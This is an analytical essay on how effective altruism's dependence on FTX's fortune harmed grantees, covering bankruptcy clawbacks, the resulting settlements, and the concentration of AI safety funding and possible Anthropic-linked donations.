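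Coefficient Giving wound down its team for prioritizing among catastrophic risks in 2025. When a forum user named Ozzie expressed regret, the team's last leader replied that, despite its name, the team had not really done what most people would call cause prioritization. It had mostly supported other teams' projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. Those teams had more expertise in their own areas and wide freedom within them, which made it hard for a separate team to add much. Ozzie still thought that comparing these risks was neglected work that probably needed a team to do well, and that it was unclear who else could do it.

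## The view that the main harm was dependence on one donor

Some commentators on the collapse thought the mistake was to rely so heavily on one fortune, and did not object to the causes the Future Fund supported. When the fortune was lost, the work it paid for was in trouble, whether or not that work was good. The recipients also had a stake in the donor's reputation, which gave them a reason not to look too closely at where the money came from.

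### Two pots of money

In the week after the collapse, Jack Lewars, who then ran One for the World, a group that signs people up to give regularly to charity, wrote that about 85% of the money effective altruists expected to receive came from two sources, which depended on the value of two or three very volatile assets. He estimated that the wealth of the FTX and Alameda founders made up about 35% of all the money available to the movement, and that FTX had been expected to provide roughly 28% to 40% of longtermist grants in 2022.

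Lewars probably took the 85% from Benjamin Todd, whose July 2021 figures showed the same share for money that donors had pledged but not yet given. Actual giving in 2021 was less lopsided, but organizations hire staff and sign leases based on the money they expect.

According to Lewars, people sometimes acknowledged this risk and then made plans as if it didn't exist. He worried that some grantees had bought buildings they could not afford to run. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, came close to this. It bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference venue. Oliver Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a Lightcone fundraising appeal from late 2024, that FTX had not paid for the venue directly but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he had never meant it to break even. He had originally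 expected the venue to need about $1 million a year in donations, but demand was higher than he had planned for, and he now expected it to cover its costs in 2025.

The large donors also made it harder to find other donors. Lewars had heard people reduce Todd's careful argument about a funding overhang to the claim that effective altruism was "overfunded", and conclude that nobody should bother earning to give. At a London conference in 2021, he met several people who were earning to give and felt completely undervalued. The organizers had at first turned down one of them, who also sat on the boards of effective altruist organizations. A movement that discourages its smaller donors while it has two large ones will have less money left if one of the large ones fails.

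### Who should have checked FTX

After the collapse, many outsiders said effective altruists should have seen that FTX was a fraud. Many people in the movement replied that professional investors had missed it too. FTX had raised about $2 billion, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and the Ontario teachers' pension plan.

In *If Professional Investors Missed This* (jefftk, 2022), written five days after the bankruptcy, Jeff Kaufman disagreed with both groups. He did not think that young founders or an office in the Bahamas were strong signs of fraud. But he thought the reply about investors excused the movement too easily, because the movement had much more at stake than the investors did.

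An investment firm that puts 1% of its money into each of 100 start-ups could sensibly invest in one that it thinks has a 25% chance of being a fraud. A fraud would cost the firm the same 1% as an honest failure, and one great success could pay for dozens of failures. But by Lewars's estimate, FTX made up 35% of effective altruism's portfolio, and many organizations were counting on its grants.

Kaufman added that a reputation, unlike an ordinary investment, can fall below zero. Sequoia could write off its stake with mild embarrassment, but the effective altruism movement risked more damage to its reputation because it had helped to create Bankman-Fried as a donor and had held him up as a model. 80,000 Hours had once featured him on its homepage as an example of earning to give, and he had later sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American branch.

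Some effective altruists evaluated companies for a living, and the movement could also have hired outsiders to evaluate FTX. Kaufman suspected that nobody did so because no person or organization in the movement was responsible for it, and each could assume that another was quietly looking into it. He was not sure that more checking would have prevented the fraud, though it might have made people more careful with FTX's money.

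I doubt that a charity's questions would have exposed the fraud. Even lenders accepted very little information from cryptocurrency companies. White's *Not just one bad apple* quotes trial testimony from the founder of BlockFi, which had lent FTX's companies hundreds of millions of dollars, that most of the balance sheets BlockFi received from cryptocurrency companies were unaudited. But a grantee did not need to detect the fraud to ask whether the Fund had an endowment. It had none, and an organization that knew this in the spring of 2022 could have hired more slowly or asked for its money up front.

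The people best placed to ask questions about the funding had roles with both the donor and the recipient. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. The Charity Commission, the British regulator, investigated the British charity. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that one trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, evidently Beckstead and MacAskill. It was sometimes unclear which organization they were acting for. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

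The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and praised the other trustees for moving quickly to protect the money after FTX failed. Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, which reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the criminal fraud. The charity did not publish the details of the review. Its chief executive acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, since people can have good reasons to distrust a donor without knowing that he is stealing.

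### What the grantees lost

The Fund failed to pay about half or more of the money it had promised. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some recipients who had no money, others who feared they would have to return what they had received, and others who wondered whether it was right to keep it.

A Reuters investigation, summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had won more than $13 million in total. Some of these researchers never received what the Fund had promised. Others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Kaufman thought FTX might have been paying part of his salary, and asked his employer to hold back any pay that came from an FTX grant.

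Individual grantees had the least protection. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), written by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel days after the bankruptcy, acknowledged that some grantees needed to know whether they could pay their rent. Career grants had made this worse, because someone who turns down a job to take a grant, as Braden Leach did, usually can't accept the job later. Anyone who had done this and was still waiting for a payment in November had lost both incomes.

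A grantee with a binding promise could file a claim against the bankrupt company like any other creditor. The counsel warned that claims by FTX's customers might leave nothing for these grantees.

### How a bankruptcy estate takes back a gift

A company that is about to fail may pay off its friends or give away what it has left, and its other creditors then get less. Bankruptcy law therefore lets the company's estate, the legal body that collects its assets and repays its debts, undo some of those payments. When the estate demands money back in this way, people call it a clawback. The main routes were these:

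| Route | Payments it covers | What the estate must show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference claim | The 90 days before the bankruptcy | The company paid one creditor ahead of the others |
| Fraudulent transfer, federal law | The two years before | The company meant to cheat its creditors, or it got too little in return while it was insolvent |
| Fraudulent transfer, Delaware law | Generally the four years before | Much the same as under federal law |

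"Fraudulent transfer" is a misleading name, because the recipient may have done nothing wrong and the company may have meant no harm. The estate can win by showing that the company was insolvent (it owed more than it owned) and did not receive "reasonably equivalent value" for what it paid. A charitable grant almost always fails the second test, because it gives the company nothing that its creditors could sell. A court would probably want something more tangible than the better reputation that FTX arguably bought with its grants.

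So most cases depended on when FTX became insolvent. According to White, the estate's lawyers argued that this was certainly no later than early 2021, a year before the Fund opened. If they were right, the estate could in principle recover every grant the Fund had paid. The lawyers used several of these rules together. FTX Trading's *Complaint for Avoidance and Recovery of Transfers* (2023), a suit against other recipients of FTX's money, cites both the federal bankruptcy code and the Delaware statute.

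The American half of Effective Ventures is the clearest example of how the rules worked. It had received about $25.24 million from FTX and its affiliates, according to people who read the settlement papers and commented on a forum post by Habryka. About $22.54 million of this came in 2022, well within the federal two-year limit, and the organization had no obvious defense against a claim for that money. The other $2.7 million or so came in 2018 and 2019. Most of it was given more than four years before FTX failed, and it would have been much harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent so early.

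The charity repaid all of the money from 2022, which was 89% of the total, and kept the rest. Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported in November 2023 that FTX had asked the court to approve the deal. Jason, a commenter who followed the bankruptcy closely, thought the charity had probably given up a hopeless defense of the newer gifts so that FTX would drop its claims to the older ones.

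The estate could also pursue people who had received the money secondhand, though those who had given something of value for it in good faith had better defenses. According to the settlement papers, this applied to the American charity's own grantees, and suing many of the smaller ones would cost more than it recovered.

### The settlements

These are the main repayments by organizations connected to effective altruism:

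| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, US | $25.24M, including $22.54M in 2022 | $22.54M |
| Effective Ventures, UK | $4.25M in 2022 | $4.25M |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M | About half |
| GiveWell | $1.5M, through another charity | $625,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M, less costs |

Effective Ventures' *EV updates* confirmed that its two charities had repaid a total of $26,786,503. The charities said that this money had either come from FTX or been set aside with its donor's agreement, so none of their projects would have to find more. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If so, the movement relied on its other large donor to resolve its trouble with FTX.

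Lightcone fought the FTX estate's effort to recover its grants. By Habryka's account, Lightcone had spent almost all of the money by the time FTX collapsed, and the estate rejected its offer of much of what was left. In May 2024 FTX sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, for the return of a fraudulent transfer, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone eventually returned about half of the money and spent another 15% of it on lawyers. Habryka said the defense took most of his energy for a year. Jaan Tallinn and an associated company provided $1.7 million toward the settlement, and Tallinn will recover part of this by halving his future grants to Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

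The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, had a much easier time. It announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law said. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. It said the question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX funds.

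Lewars had suggested that grantees would have been safe from clawbacks if FTX had given through a proper charity. GiveWell's case suggests that this would have helped only partly. GiveWell received its $1.5 million from the New Ventures Fund, a charity which had received it from FTX, and in May 2022 passed it on to the groups it recommends. The FTX estate asked each of the two charities to repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. This payment protected the recommended groups from further demands.

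Cleary (2024) told the bankruptcy court in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations across all causes. By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. It started with the largest gifts and decided that the smallest were not worth pursuing. People with small grants would still have had reason to worry at first. Open Philanthropy's legal team wrote in *FTX Examiner Report* that it knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money.

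The $70 million recovered is 37% of the $190 million that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits had said they gave in all. Recipients later had to return a good deal of what FTX appeared to add to its causes in 2022. The $70 million is also about the lower estimate of what the Future Fund had paid out, but the two sums are different money because the recoveries include gifts from other parts of FTX.

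The estate had until November 2024 to file new suits, and it filed more than 30 in a few days that month, some against nonprofits and political groups. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, anyone who had not been sued by then or agreed to extend the deadline was probably safe under American law. One reader, a grantee in New Zealand, pointed out that the limit there was six years. Another, whose grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue, gave all of it to global health and poverty charities after the deadline passed.

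By then it was less obvious who had a moral claim to the money. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that the vast majority of customers were likely to receive about 118% of what FTX had owed them. Those debts were valued in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy, so customers whose bitcoin had since risen in price could still feel cheated. Hedge funds had bought many of the claims for a few cents on the dollar and made the largest profits. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* considers what a grantee should do with $6,000 of unspent money. The grantee could not assume that returning it would help a victim.

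### In defense of large donors

Most of the Fund's grantees would probably have preferred a large, unreliable donor to no donor. A small team with a lot of money could approve Leach's grant within a day and back projects that a committee would have argued over for months. A commenter on the Aceso Under Glass post questioned how much repayment hurts a charity. If a fraudster gives $500,000 to a cancer charity, and the charity spends it on research and then has to repay it, the research has still happened.

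This is a good argument when the money went to something the charity would have paid for anyway. GiveWell came out ahead, since its recommended charities received $1.5 million and it gave back less than half of that. The argument works less well for an organization that expanded because of the grant. That organization has to pay lawyers and repay the money from a later budget, when other donors may be harder to find. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million.

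Finding more donors is also expensive. Lewars accepted that nearly every movement gets most of its money from a few people, so he wanted more very rich donors as well as more ordinary ones. One reader thought effective altruists had focused too much on young technology billionaires. The world has roughly 3,300 billionaires, and the reader suggested trying some of the older ones, such as oil magnates and owners of retail chains. Lewars supported the idea, though he expected many of them to think giving should be local.

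Lewars thought that asking existing donors to sell some of their shares and put the money somewhere safe would often fail, even though it seems easier. If the founders of FTX had sold a large stake, they could have crashed its price, and someone who made that a condition of friendship might have lost the donation. Keeping the shares can also be a good bet. A charity can still protect itself without controlling a donor's investments. If the donor's wealth is volatile, it can spend the money more slowly, or refuse to start anything permanent until the money has arrived.

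The Alignment Research Center's experience is the best support for Lewars's argument. The Center had accepted FTX's money and knew no more about Bankman-Fried's fraud than other grantees did. But it had other donors and most of its grant was unspent, which was enough to make FTX's collapse an administrative task for the Center rather than a disaster.

### Whether the field depends less on one donor now

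The organizations are less exposed to each other. When Effective Ventures' projects shared a legal structure, a demand over money meant for one could threaten the others, even those that had received none of it. Effective Ventures decided to make the projects legally independent, which it expected to take one to two years.

Funding has not diversified nearly as much. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of what the three main AI safety funders gave. In 2025, renamed Coefficient Giving, it supplied 81% of the total from the four funders with figures in Manifund's bulletin.

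Part of the increase comes from the 2025 figure's broader definition of AI safety. If only half of Coefficient Giving's money counted under the older definition, its share would be about 68%. Both totals leave out donors such as Schmidt Sciences. Even so, the field appears to have become more dependent on its largest donor after FTX failed.

Coefficient Giving's share may fall in 2026. Based on plans and estimates for that year, it would provide 66% of the combined funding from itself, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, or 79% if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded. Most of the fall therefore depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a new donor with a large stake in one AI company.

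Regranting has survived, but on a small scale. Manifund moved $7 million in the first ten months of 2026, less than a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend that year. A larger system, the S-Process, uses software to combine the judgments of many independent evaluators and several funders. Lightcone helped build it, and Habryka says it distributed more than $100 million in five years, mostly for Tallinn's fund and similar donors. These systems spread out the decisions about who gets a grant, but they don't protect grantees if the donor stops giving.

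A donor can also stop giving without going bankrupt. Habryka wrote in 2024 that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would no longer accept recommendations from Open Philanthropy to fund Lightcone. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding, and that the obstacle was the possible damage to Moskovitz's reputation. FTX and Good Ventures had been two of Lightcone's three largest funders. Lightcone was then relying on the third, which was withholding half of its grants to recover the cost of the settlement.

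Habryka was asking for money when he wrote this, so he had a reason to say that his work was good and that only politics stood in the way. But the problem persisted a year later, when habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, again appealed to individual donors, arguing that political pressure limited what the large institutions could fund. In 2022 grantees had suffered from a donor's bad reputation, but here the harm from concentration came from a donor protecting his own reputation from a grantee.

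### Anthropic's new donors

The next large fortune may come from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all its cofounders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match those donations. He did not say how much of this would go to AI safety.

Anthropic's public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so each 1% of the company was worth $15 billion. Someone who owned 1% and gave away 80% of it would give $12 billion, or $600 million a year over 20 years. That is more than half of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. Todd had once warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. If Anthropic lost that much before the donor sold any shares, the gift would shrink to $120 million a year.

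This resembles the position in 2021 in several ways. Most of the promised money is tied up in one young company, Anthropic, whose value has risen about 400-fold since Bankman-Fried invested in it. Its founders share many of the field's beliefs about the danger of AI, so their gifts would tend to strengthen views that are already common. Tallinn, one of the field's existing donors, also invested in Anthropic and may be exposed to it too. If an organization found three new donors among Anthropic's staff, their money would still all come from one company.

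Anthropic's shares belong to many people, who can disagree about causes and give at different times, whereas four FTX insiders paid for the Future Fund. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and its owners can eventually sell their shares on an open market. They can also give shares to a foundation, which could sell them and keep the money even if the company later failed. Bankman-Fried kept almost everything in his companies and paid for grants as he went along. Nobody has accused Anthropic's founders of funding their gifts with customers' deposits.

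On the other hand, Anthropic's owners have a direct financial interest in AI that Bankman-Fried mostly lacked, apart from his investment in the company. Safety researchers test Anthropic's models, advise governments on how to regulate them and sometimes argue that companies like it should slow down. If they succeed, their donors could lose money. Kaufman's question about who was responsible for checking FTX would also apply to Anthropic, and some of the people best qualified to check it could be paid from its founders' donations. Putting the shares in an independent foundation and selling them would reduce this conflict of interest, but only if the people who choose the grants don't own Anthropic shares.
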